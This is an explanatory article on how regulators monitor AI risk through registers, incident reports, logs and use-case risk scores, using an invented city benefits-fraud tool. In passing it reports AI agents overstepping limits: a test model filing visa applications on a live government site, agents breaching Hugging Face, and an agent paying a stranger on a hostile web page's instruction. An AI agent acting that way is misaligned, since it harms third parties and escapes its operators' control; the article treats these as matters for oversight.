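# Monitoring and measuring AI risk for regulation: registers, incident reports and use-case risk scores

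## What a government must know before it can enforce an AI rule

Monitoring artificial intelligence (AI) risk for regulation means that public authorities find out which AI systems exist, how dangerous each use of them is, what the systems have done, what has gone wrong, and whether companies' accounts of all this are true. Laws passed by the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) depend on this work. They require companies to assess dangers, publish part of what they find and report certain failures to a public body.

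Such a law is hard to enforce because the firm that built the AI system or the organisation that runs it holds most of the relevant facts, including the training data, test results and records of past decisions. A health inspector can walk into a restaurant kitchen and look, but an official checking whether an AI system treats people unfairly sees only a web form and a decision letter from outside. Even access to the internal records and data may not be enough. The European Commission points out in its overview *AI Act* that often nobody can find out why a system reached a given decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example when applying for a public benefit.

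### A city and its fraud tool

In this invented example, a city receives 40,000 claims for housing benefit a year. It has bought an AI tool from a software company that reads each claim and flags the ones that look like fraud. A caseworker checks the flagged claims, and the city may delay payment until the check is finished.

The software company is the *provider*, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. (US state laws use the term "developer".) The city is the *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The provider knows how it trained and tested the tool, and the city knows which tenants waited for their money, but an authority starts out knowing neither.

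A *use case* is the use of an AI system for a particular purpose, in a particular setting and on particular people. If the same company sold the same software to a bank to screen loan applications, that would be a different use case, with different people at risk.

An authority that wants to hold the city and its supplier to a rule has to answer five questions:

1. What exists? The authority looks this up in a *register*, a list of AI systems or uses that it keeps or can open. If the tool is missing from the list, no official will think to ask the city about it.
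2. How risky is it? For a single use case, the authority can work from a *risk score*, a number or level that decides which duties apply. A *general-purpose model* can be put to many uses, so no single use case describes its risk, and somebody has to test what the model is able to do.
3. What did it do? The evidence here is the *log*, a time-stamped record, made automatically, of what the system did. With a log, an inspector can find the day the tool flagged a particular tenant and the data it had in front of it.
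4. What went wrong? Officials learn this from incident reports, some of which companies must file and some of which come from the people affected.
5. Is the account true? This takes *verification*: checking a company's statement against evidence that the company does not control. Here the authority needs powers more than records, such as the power to demand documents, to have an outsider audit the company or to protect an employee who comes forward.

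Everything else depends on the fifth. If the city reports that it had no incidents last year, the tool may have worked well, or nobody at the city may have looked for incidents.

### Risk, hazards and incidents

In the AI Act and most safety regulation, *risk* means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Suppose the city's tool delays an honest tenant's payment by two weeks in one claim out of 100, and causes an honest tenant to lose their home in one claim out of 10,000. Over 40,000 claims a year, that makes 400 delays and 4 evictions (these numbers are also invented). The two risks are equal if losing a home is exactly 100 times as bad as waiting two weeks, and eviction is the bigger risk if it is worse than that. Better data on the tool would make both counts more accurate, but somebody would still have to judge how much worse an eviction is than a delay, and defend that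 judgement.

Harm usually develops in stages, which regulators describe with three terms. A *hazard* is a condition or event that could lead to harm. In the city, it might be an address file three months out of date, so that a tenant who has just moved appears to live in two places. If the tool flags that tenant but the caseworker spots the mistake before any payment stops, it is a *near miss*, an event that could have become an incident but did not. If the payment stops and the tenant falls behind with the rent, it is an *incident*, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or broke a limit set for it. (Each law narrows this last definition in its own way.) The same outdated file contributes to both the near miss and the incident, but an authority that hears only of incidents learns about the file after a tenant has been harmed.

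Incident counts also mislead unless the authority knows the system's *exposure*, or how much it is used. Ten wrongly stopped payments are one in 4,000 of the city's 40,000 claims but one in 100 of a small town's 1,000 claims, a rate forty times as high. An authority that receives only the counts would treat the city and the town as equally well run.

### The early case for public monitoring

Before the laws existed, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should collect facts like these. They noted that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but had nothing similar for AI. Governments mostly called in experts when a problem came up, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow and too haphazard. Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge research centre on existential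 risk, and Clark worked at the AI company Anthropic, which gave him a commercial stake in how governments would monitor the industry.

Whittlestone and Clark based their proposal on a distinction between measurement and monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring means doing so repeatedly to detect changes. They illustrated the difference with facial analysis. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its systems in response. The following year NIST, the US standards institute, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Each study measured performance at only one point in time. Because providers keep updating their systems,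 one that passes a test may fail it a few months later, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously.

They advised starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy need, because they saw an obvious risk that a measurement body would produce figures no decision-maker uses. The pilots they suggested included a national record of concrete harms from AI, counts of AI systems in use in each sector, and monitoring of who controls the talent, data and computing power needed for AI progress. Current laws in California, New York and Illinois also use computing power to define the "frontier models" they cover, with a threshold of more than 10^26 operations in training.

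Under a footnote in the 2021 proposal, however, governments would look only at what is commercially available and would not seek more information than a standard customer could get. That is enough to assess facial recognition software, which an agency can buy and test, but not the city's tool. An official could perhaps buy a copy of the tool, but the harm depends on the city's own data and on what its caseworkers do with a flag, neither of which an official can buy. A customer also could not examine a model that a company has trained but not yet released. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that without visibility into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. At a minimum, the paper calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, plus protection for whistleblowers.

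Whittlestone and Clark also predicted what would happen if governments did not build ways to monitor AI. Companies would deploy harmful systems that governments had no tools to address. The information gap between state and industry would widen, and legislators caught by surprise would write rushed, imprecise laws. Private interests would fund their own measurement schemes to serve commercial goals. Governments have since built some monitoring, so these predictions can't be tested directly, but there is evidence of how wide the information gap still was a few years later.

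### The California Report and the case for incident reporting

Much of that evidence appears in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. The report draws on an index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed in 2024. On average, they scored 47% for disclosing risks, 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce those risks, and 15% for disclosing downstream impact, meaning how people use the models and with what effects. The last score is the most worrying for an authority, because exposure and harm are the hardest things to reconstruct from outside. The data on use that the report does cite come from Anthropic's own index of how people use its model Claude. This fits the 2021 paper's prediction of private measurement, though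 it does not show that commercial interests distorted the numbers.

Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify", and *adverse-event reporting* is a central part of it. The term comes from medicine, where doctors and manufacturers report unexpected reactions to drugs and vaccines. Designers of such a system must decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must or may file one, and who can read it.

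The best argument for incident reporting is that a regulator does not have to guess what will go wrong. Tests before release can check only for failures that someone has imagined, whereas a reporting rule can define events by their results, such as injury, damage to property or financial loss, and the regulator can learn the causes from the reports. Nobody at the city would have listed "stale address file" as a danger to test for, but twenty reports of recently moved tenants losing payments would point to it. Bommasani and colleagues add that companies which spot a problem early can fix it before it becomes expensive, and that pooled reports can expose a weakness shared by many systems. They also argue that reporting is fairly cheap, since a company bears a reporting cost only when something has happened.

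The paper's claim about cost fits poorly with its own evidence. It cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency CISA will need billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review mandatory reports of cyber incidents. The paper argues that the benefits probably far exceed this, but it relies on estimates of the cost of cyber incidents that it admits vary widely. Collecting reports is cheap, but reading and investigating them is expensive, and a regulator that underfunds that work will get little from the reports it collects.

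Underreporting may be the more serious problem. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance is low even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. In the city, a tenant whose payment is late does not know that software flagged the claim, and the housing office has little reason to disclose its mistakes. The proposed remedies are incentives, such as a promise not to punish those who report, and a focus on risks that companies themselves want to hear about. Reporters must also be able to notice the event, so a reporting duty is of little use to an authority if the system keeps no logs.

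They advise starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms and widening it as reports come in. Reporting should be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and the reports should go to agencies that know the field and already have the power to act. They also suggest that a developer that tests enough before release and publishes a summary could be exempt from mandatory reporting. This looks doubtful, because reporting is meant to catch what testing missed, and the exemption would stop the reports that regulators could learn most from.

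### From recommendation to law

California acted on the report within months. An analysis for the California State Assembly says the bill that became SB 53 "seeks to implement the recommendations" of the report. The statute, archived in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), follows the advice to combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. The state's emergency office now runs a portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where both developers and members of the public can file reports. The statute also follows the advice to start narrow, since the reporting duty covers only a short list of grave events involving the most powerful models. The list omits ordinary financial loss, which the report had counted among the harms worth reporting. SB 53's duties began on 1 January 2026, as CalMatters (2025) reported.

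New York and Illinois have largely copied California's design but changed who receives the reports. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers report to an office inside the state's financial regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that bring the act into line with California's, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which has developers report to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. SB 315 is also the first state AI law to require independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

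The EU's AI Act is much broader and sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from banned to minimal. A *high-risk system* is one whose purpose or product type makes it subject to the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. The European Commission includes certain uses that control access to essential public services, so the invented city's tool would plausibly qualify if the city were in the EU. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

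The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Whittlestone and Clark had warned in 2021 that the EU's planned checks on high-risk systems would need clear baseline standards, and that without government involvement industry might end up assessing itself.

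As of December 2026, none of these four laws requires anyone to report a mistake by a tool like the city's. The EU law will start requiring such reports a year from now. The three state laws cover only frontier models and the most serious failures, so they will not require such reports unless they are amended.

| Law | Main dates | Who receives incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (uses listed in Annex III); 2 August 2028 (AI in regulated products, Annex I) | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident happened |
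| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | New office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 for most duties; 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |

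## Registers of AI systems and logs of what they do

Whether the city's fraud tool appears in a register depends first on what the designers of the register chose to list.

### Models, systems or use cases

A register can have one entry per model, per system or per use case. Suppose a software company built a tool on another firm's general-purpose model, then sold it to 50 cities for fraud checks and to 10 banks for screening loan applications (the numbers are invented). A register of models or of systems would have one entry for all of this, while a register of use cases would have 60, one for each customer.

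If researchers find a flaw in the model, officials can use a model register to find the firm that can repair it, but not to find any tenants. With a system register, they can find the software company, which has a list of customers. But each city feeds the tool its own data and chooses its own cut-off for flagging a claim, and the company's entry covers neither. Only the use-case register shows that this city uses the tool on people who could lose their homes. It also takes the most work to maintain, and its 60 entries look unrelated unless each one lists the underlying system and model. With that information, an official who hears that one city's address file is out of date can write to the other 49 cities.

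Any of these registers will miss software that people download and run for themselves. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI *agents*, systems that take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. The maker of a downloaded tool may not know who runs it or for what, so a register could list the tool without recording any of its uses.

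### The EU database of high-risk systems

The AI Act combines two of these units. Article 71 requires the European Commission to run a public database of high-risk systems, and Article 49 sets out who must register. A provider of a system for one of the uses listed in Annex III must register itself and the system before putting it on the market. A public authority that wants to use the system must then register its use and link it to the provider's entry. Private deployers do not have to register their use. If the invented city and banks were in the EU, the database would show the city's use of the tool but not which banks use the software on loan applicants.

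The provider's entry covers the system's purpose, the data it uses, roughly how it works, the countries where it is available, and whether it is still in service. The city would add summaries of its assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and data protection. No field records how many people the system is used on, so the database can't supply an exposure figure.

The public cannot see database entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. These go into a restricted section with fewer fields, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).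 There are reasons for secrecy in these areas, but the people affected have little chance of discovering the systems for themselves.

A provider may decide that its AI system poses no significant risk even though Annex III of the EU AI Act lists that kind of use, for example because the system only does a narrow clerical task. Under the 2024 Act, the provider still had to register the system and give its grounds. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this duty (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). The provisional agreement that Parliament and Council reached in May 2026 does require registration (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*). I think the legislators were right to keep this requirement.

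Without it, an official who found no entry for the city's tool could not tell whether the provider had judged the tool harmless or had never filed.

The database can't yet help with a tool like the city's, because the high-risk duties for Annex III uses don't start until December 2027. Older tools may stay off the list for longer, because the 2024 Act gave providers and public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in public use comply.

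### The US federal inventories

US federal agencies have had to list their AI use cases since a 2020 executive order. The lists cover only the federal government's own uses, so a tool run by a city would not appear. The latest edition, for 2025, has 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

The growth rate is less certain because sources start from different totals. GovExec counts 1,757 use cases for 2024, which makes the increase 105%. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* starts from roughly 2,133, which makes it 69%. FedScoop reports that NASA's entries rose by about 2,260% to 425, which implies about 18 the year before. Asked whether the overall rise came from better reporting or new uses, Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop, "It's probably both and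 also NASA." Most entries are also still pilots or at earlier stages, so the total overstates how much AI the agencies have in operation.

In other ways, the total is too low. The White House budget office, OMB, decided it was impractical to list every use of ordinary commercial software. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies must list such uses individually only if they are "high-impact". For the rest, agencies just certify once a year that the uses exist. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't even have to make that certification.

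This makes a lot depend on the high-impact label, which brings minimum risk-management duties. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent rebuild of the 2025 data, counts 445 high-impact systems, about 12% of the total. Agencies presumed another 110 systems to be high-impact but then decided they were not. Like the EU's opt-out registrations, those 110 entries show an auditor where to look first. Searching the data for the words "high-impact" returns both groups, 555 systems in all, and so overstates the number of high-impact systems.

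Register entries can also be wrong or incomplete. When GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies in 2023, it told 15 of them to add missing information and make their data comply with the guidance. The agencies may have improved since then.

### Missing entries in the Dutch register

An official cannot tell from a register alone what is missing from it. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked the country's public algorithm register for government bodies by asking 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out. The organisations named 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. Registration was not legally required at the time, which probably explains much of the gap. The true gap may have been wider, because the auditors could count only the systems that the organisations reported.

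The same check would work on any register. Officials could compare the entries with purchasing records, for instance, and ask the city why it pays a software company for fraud detection but lists no such tool.

### A register entry for the benefits tool

The entry below is invented. It includes more than the EU database requires, mainly the scale of use and the location of the logs.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
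|---|---|---|
| Use case | Picks housing-benefit claims for fraud checks | What exists? How risky is it? |
| Deployer and contact | City housing office, head of claims | What exists? |
| Provider, system and version | Software company, version 4.2 | What exists? What went wrong elsewhere? |
| Underlying model | Name and version of the general-purpose model | What went wrong elsewhere? |
| Scale | 40,000 claims a year, 2,000 flagged | How risky is it? How high is the incident rate? |
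| Effect on people | Payment may wait until a caseworker has checked the claim | How risky is it? |
| Data sources | Claim form, city address file | What went wrong? |
| Risk level and grounds | High, because it can delay an essential benefit | Is the account true? |
| Status and last change | In use; cut-off for flags lowered in January 2027 | What did it do? |
| Logs | City and provider, kept for 24 months | What did it do? Is the account true? |

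### What the AI Act requires of logs

A register entry describes the tool in general, so an inspector who wants to know why one tenant's payments stopped in March needs the log. Four articles of the AI Act cover logs and the monitoring that depends on them.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | Build in automatic recording of events | Lifetime of the system |
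| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control, watch how the system runs and warn the provider of risks | At least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Lifetime of the system |

Article 12 specifies what the log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police list. That log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. For other systems, the article requires only that the log help people spot risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. A provider could plausibly meet that standard with a log that omits the age of the address file.

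The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a benefits tool. A tenant might lose a payment in March, fall behind with the rent, and first speak to a lawyer in November, when the city could lawfully have deleted the log. The lawyer might then be unable to find out what the tool did in the tenant's case, but could still find out how it was supposed to work, because providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years. The Act also requires the period for keeping logs to suit the system's purpose, so an authority could argue that the city should have kept the log longer.

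Companies can also take months to disclose an event. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Under a six-month retention rule, an outside investigator who asked for the May records on the day of the disclosure would have had only weeks before they could be deleted.

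Article 72 gives providers a reason to read the logs as well as store them, because it requires *post-market monitoring* under a written plan. The Act defines this as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to identify any need for immediate correction. The Commission's 2025 proposal removed the requirement that all plans follow one harmonised model, according to a summary by the Council of the EU. That saves providers some work but makes their findings harder for an authority to compare.

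Digital Policy Alert lists the duties to monitor AI systems and report serious incidents as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in some products that EU safety laws already cover. If that is right, providers of those products must monitor and report two years before they have to build in the logs that would show what happened.

### What evidence an investigator needs

An organization can keep logs and still be unable to use them when it is attacked. The US cybersecurity agency CISA built its August 2026 logging guidance for federal agencies around this problem, as Zorz (2026) explains in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*.

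The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends that logs of AI systems include at least the prompts, the outputs, the calls the model made to other software, its searches for documents, and the identity of the person or system behind each interaction. Darinor's security blog post *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) argues that ordinary logging leaves out what the model had in front of it, why it chose a particular tool and on whose authority it acted. It recommends saving a copy of the full context before each step, along with a fingerprint of the system's settings, in storage that the agent cannot rewrite. Why the model chose a tool is the hardest of the three to establish, because the saved context shows everything the model could have responded to but not which parts affected its choice.

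In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which the US government now calls "super intelligence" agents. The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence when responding to an incident. The third and fourth cover monitoring for unexpected activity and making sure the monitors work.

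Under the document's definitions, a *control incident* involves significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. If an agent sends money to a stranger because a hostile web page told it to, the agencies do not treat the agent as the primary cause. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the record of the payment, the operator's instructions and everything the agent read before it paid.

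The practices are not legally binding, and the agencies are still working out the details. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin dated 2 November, lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls instead for reporting laws that specify which data frontier developers must preserve. The case for this is strong, because a company that chooses which records to keep also limits, perhaps unintentionally, which questions an investigator can later answer. The brief cites the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, where voluntary investigations produced useful lessons but left important questions open.

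GovAI also wants more reliable *agent attribution*, the ability to trace an action to the agent that took it and the people responsible for that agent. When an agent fills in a form on a website, the site's owner may see only a network address. If the agent carried an identifier, the owner could report it, and the company that issued it could look up the account, the instructions and the log. This requires a register as well as a log, because someone has to keep a list of what each identifier refers to. Attribution is harder for agents that people run from downloaded software, because there may be no company to issue the identifier or keep the list.

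### Who holds which records

Even for the city's tool, no single organisation has a complete record. The software company knows which version was running and how it calculated the score, while the city knows what the caseworker decided and when the money arrived. If the tool sends each claim to a general-purpose model over the internet, the model's developer may hold a third set of records.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep logs only when those logs are "under their control". This leaves a gap when a supplier further up the chain holds the useful log. Darinor gives the default retention period for OpenAI's API as 30 days, and under some customers' terms OpenAI retains nothing. After a month, a city that relied on its supplier's copy could have no record of what the model received.

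The city can close most of this gap by requiring the company, in its contract, to keep its logs as long as the city keeps its own and to hand them over on request. The two sets of logs also need a shared reference number for each claim and synchronized clocks, so that an inspector can reliably match their entries.

### Privacy and the cost of keeping logs

Logs that are useful to investigators tend to compromise people's privacy. Logs from a benefits system contain people's incomes and addresses, and chatbot logs can contain almost anything. European data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and it overrides Article 19 where the two conflict.

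Keeping logs can conflict sharply with users' privacy. In May 2025, a judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from conversations that users had asked it to delete. The order preserved evidence for the lawsuit but reduced the privacy of many people who had no part in it. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to its users. Its duty to keep saving new logs ended that September.

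The Cloud Security Alliance recommends continuing to log but treating the logs as archives of sensitive data. The city could replace names with case numbers and store the key linking the two separately. It could also store a *hash* of some documents, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. A hash lets an inspector confirm that a document is the original, but nobody can rebuild the document from it, so the city would still need the address record itself to explain a wrong flag. A sensible compromise is to delete full records on a fixed schedule and suspend deletion for any claim that leads to a complaint.

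Storage costs matter much less for the city than for a company that runs agents. At an assumed 20 kilobytes per claim, the city's 40,000 claims take up 800 megabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. In a second example, also with invented numbers, a company's agents do a million tasks a day, each with 200 steps, and the text given to the agent grows evenly to 400 kilobytes by the end of a task. Saving the full text at every step takes about 40 megabytes per task, or about 7,300 terabytes over six months. Saving only what is new at each step takes 400 kilobytes per task, or about 73 terabytes over the same period, and an investigator can still reconstruct every step. A rule on what to preserve can therefore be affordable if it lets companies choose the format. Protecting the archive and paying people to search it may well cost more than storing it.

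### A log entry for one claim

This invented entry records the claim of a tenant who moved house in January. It combines the provider's records with the city's.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim reference | Case number, with the name stored separately | What did it do? |
| Time | 9 March 2027, 10:42 | What did it do? |
| System version and settings | Version 4.2, hash of settings | What did it do? Did the provider change anything? |
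| Data used | Claim form of 8 March; address file of 1 December | What went wrong? |
| Output | Score 0.81, cut-off 0.75, flagged | What did it do? |
| Main reason given | Tenant appears at two addresses | What went wrong? |
| Caseworker's decision | Hold payment; staff number, 9 March, 15:10 | What went wrong? Who decided? |
| Outcome | Claim valid; paid 14 days late | Was there an incident? How serious was it? |
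| Seal | Hash of this entry and the one before, with a copy held outside the city | Is the account true? |

The error occurred because the address file was older than the tenant's move, as the dates in the fourth row show. The seal makes it hard for anyone to change that row later without an inspector noticing. But the log stops when the payment goes out, so if the landlord had already started eviction proceedings by then, the authority would have to hear about it from the tenant.

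## How to build a risk score for a use of AI

The invented register entry gives the city's tool a risk level of "high, because it can delay an essential benefit". Another official might have written "medium, because a caseworker checks every flag", and both reasons would be true. With a scoring procedure, officials weigh the same facts in the same way for every use, and others can see where they disagree with the result.

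### Describe the use and choose the factors

Scoring starts with a description of the use case. The city's register entry already covers the purpose, the scale and what happens after a claim is flagged. The description should add who is affected (tenants on low incomes) and what staff can be expected to do, which may differ from what the manual says. If caseworkers have ten minutes per claim, some will start approving every flag.

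The scorer then chooses factors. This table uses six common ones, with invented scales and ratings. A higher number is always worse.

| Factor | A rating of 1 means | A rating of 5 means | City's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Brief inconvenience | Death or loss of a home | 5 |
| Number of people | Fewer than 100 a year | 100,000 or more a year | 3 |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo the harm within a day | The harm is permanent | 4 |
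| Vulnerability | People have easy alternatives | People have no other income or help | 4 |
| Autonomy | The tool only supplies information | The tool acts with no human check | 2 |
| Chance to appeal | Quick appeal before anything happens | No appeal | 3 |

Likelihood is missing from the list because usually nobody knows how often a tool will go wrong until it is in use. Autonomy and the chance to appeal are rough substitutes, since a mistake is more likely to reach a tenant if nobody checks it and more likely to last if the tenant can't contest it. The factors also overlap. Losing a home is severe partly because it is hard to reverse, so a score that adds severity and reversibility together counts some of the same harm twice.

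### Set the scales

Each rating needs a written definition, or two assessors will use the same number for different things. On the scale for number of people, each step is ten times the one before. The tool gets a 3 if the assessor counts the 2,000 claims it flags and a 4 if the assessor counts all 40,000 it processes. The lower count suits delayed payments, but the higher count would suit a privacy harm, because the tool processes everyone's data.

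Severity is harder to rate. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a way to assess AI risk from past incidents, defines it as the "magnitude or intensity of negative impacts". This leaves open whether to rate the typical impact or the worst plausible one. A typical wrong flag delays a payment by two weeks, which might be a 3, while the worst plausible result is an eviction, which is a 5. Rating the typical case also lowers the reversibility rating from 4 to 2, and the average of the six ratings drops from 3.5 to 2.8. If the cut-off for "high" is 3, the tool is rated high only when the scorer uses the worst plausible result.

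*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) argues that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. The scale therefore has to specify which outcome to rate. One workable rule is to rate the worst outcome the scorer expects to happen at least once while the system is in use. At the invented rate of four evictions a year, the city's tool would score 5.

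### Weight and combine the ratings

The rule for combining ratings can matter as much as the ratings. Suppose one use has ratings of 5, 1, 1 and 1, and another has four ratings of 2.

| Combining rule | Ratings 5, 1, 1, 1 | Ratings 2, 2, 2, 2 | Which use looks riskier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Maximum | 5 | 2 | The first |
| Product | 5 | 16 | The second |
| Weighted average, first factor counts for half | 3 | 2 | The first |

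Averaging the ratings lets three mild ones offset a severe one. This is reasonable when the factors compensate for each other, as when a quick appeal partly makes up for a higher error rate, but a small number of victims should not offset a death. Taking the maximum avoids this problem but ignores the other ratings, so a use with one 5 scores the same as a use with six, and many uses end up at the top level. Multiplying the ratings gives high scores to uses that are moderately bad on every factor, and a single rating of 1 keeps the product low.

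Weights express how much of one harm people would accept to avoid another, so they are value judgements and the authority should publish them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) shows how much weights can change a result. On its dashboard for general-purpose models, the user chooses a weight *w*, and the software combines a safety score *s* with a capability score *c* as *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*. On the same evidence, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 if *w* is 0, about 57 if *w* is 0.5 and 40 if *w* is 1.

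### Why risk matrices mislead

The most familiar way to combine ratings is a *risk matrix*, a grid with frequency along one side and severity along the other. Each side often has five steps, so the user multiplies two ratings from 1 to 5 to get a score from 1 to 25.

Suppose one system causes €100 of harm every day and another causes €1 billion of harm once a century. The first gets 5 for frequency and 1 for severity, and the second gets 1 and 5, so both score 5. But the first costs €36,500 a year, and the second costs an expected €10 million a year, about 270 times as much. The matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. If a daily harm of €1,000 gets 2 for severity, it scores 10, twice the score of the once-a-century disaster, although it costs only €365,000 a year.

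The mistake is to multiply ratings as if they were amounts. The ratings are *ordinal*: a 5 is worse than a 1, but nothing in the numbers shows how much worse. In this example, the two severities differ by a factor of ten million and their ratings by a factor of five. If each step on both scales stands for a power of ten, the correct operation is to add:

log₁₀(expected yearly loss) = log₁₀(events per year) + log₁₀(loss per event)

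For the daily harm, that gives 2.56 + 2 = 4.56, and 10^4.56 is about 36,500. For the rare disaster, it gives −2 + 9 = 7, and 10^7 is 10 million, so the two are no longer tied.

Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Where frequent harms tend to be small and rare ones large, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random. Such mixtures of harms are quite common, according to an explanation of Cox's paper on the blog Eight to Late (2009). The city's tool has this mixture, with many delays and few evictions.

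*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. Cox accepts matrices if they are used with caution and the judgements built into them are carefully explained. Fully quantitative methods need numbers that are hard to find. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed scoring method for AI systems, derives likelihood from how often each kind of failure appears in a public database of AI incidents. But these counts can't give a failure rate without data on how much the systems were used.

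Before launch, the city might estimate that between 40 and 800 honest tenants a year will wait for their money. A year of its own logs would narrow that range. Some harms, such as discrimination, have no agreed monetary value, so a scheme needs rules for them as well as calculations.

Multiplying ratings also creates false precision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a provider that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying ratings for likelihood, severity and observability. It found no clear account of how the provider sets the component ratings. The product of three ratings from 1 to 4 can take only 16 different values, so the scale is coarser than a score out of 64 suggests. A hazard's score might drop from 36 to 24 because one assessor chose a 2 where a colleague would have chosen a 3.

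### Set cut-offs and rules that override the total

Duties depend on the risk level, so the score needs cut-offs between levels. A sensible way to set them is to score some uses whose dangers officials already understand and adjust the cut-offs until those uses fall into the right levels. The authority should also count how many uses would fall into each level. If it can inspect 20 uses a year, a top level with 2,000 uses will not help it choose which to inspect. It should fix the cut-offs before it scores new uses, because moving them afterwards gives every provider near a cut-off a reason to dispute its level.

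An *override* sets a minimum risk level regardless of the total score. A city might decide that any use that could make someone lose their home is at least "high", and that an illegal use gets no score because nobody may run it. Overrides fix the main defect of averages. The EU's list of high-risk uses works similarly, because a use with a listed purpose normally carries the duties without anyone calculating a score. But if most uses trigger an override, the total decides little and officials may as well drop it.

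### Residual risk and credit for safeguards

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards. A scheme should record the risk both before and after safeguards, because two uses with the same residual risk can differ greatly in what happens if a safeguard fails.

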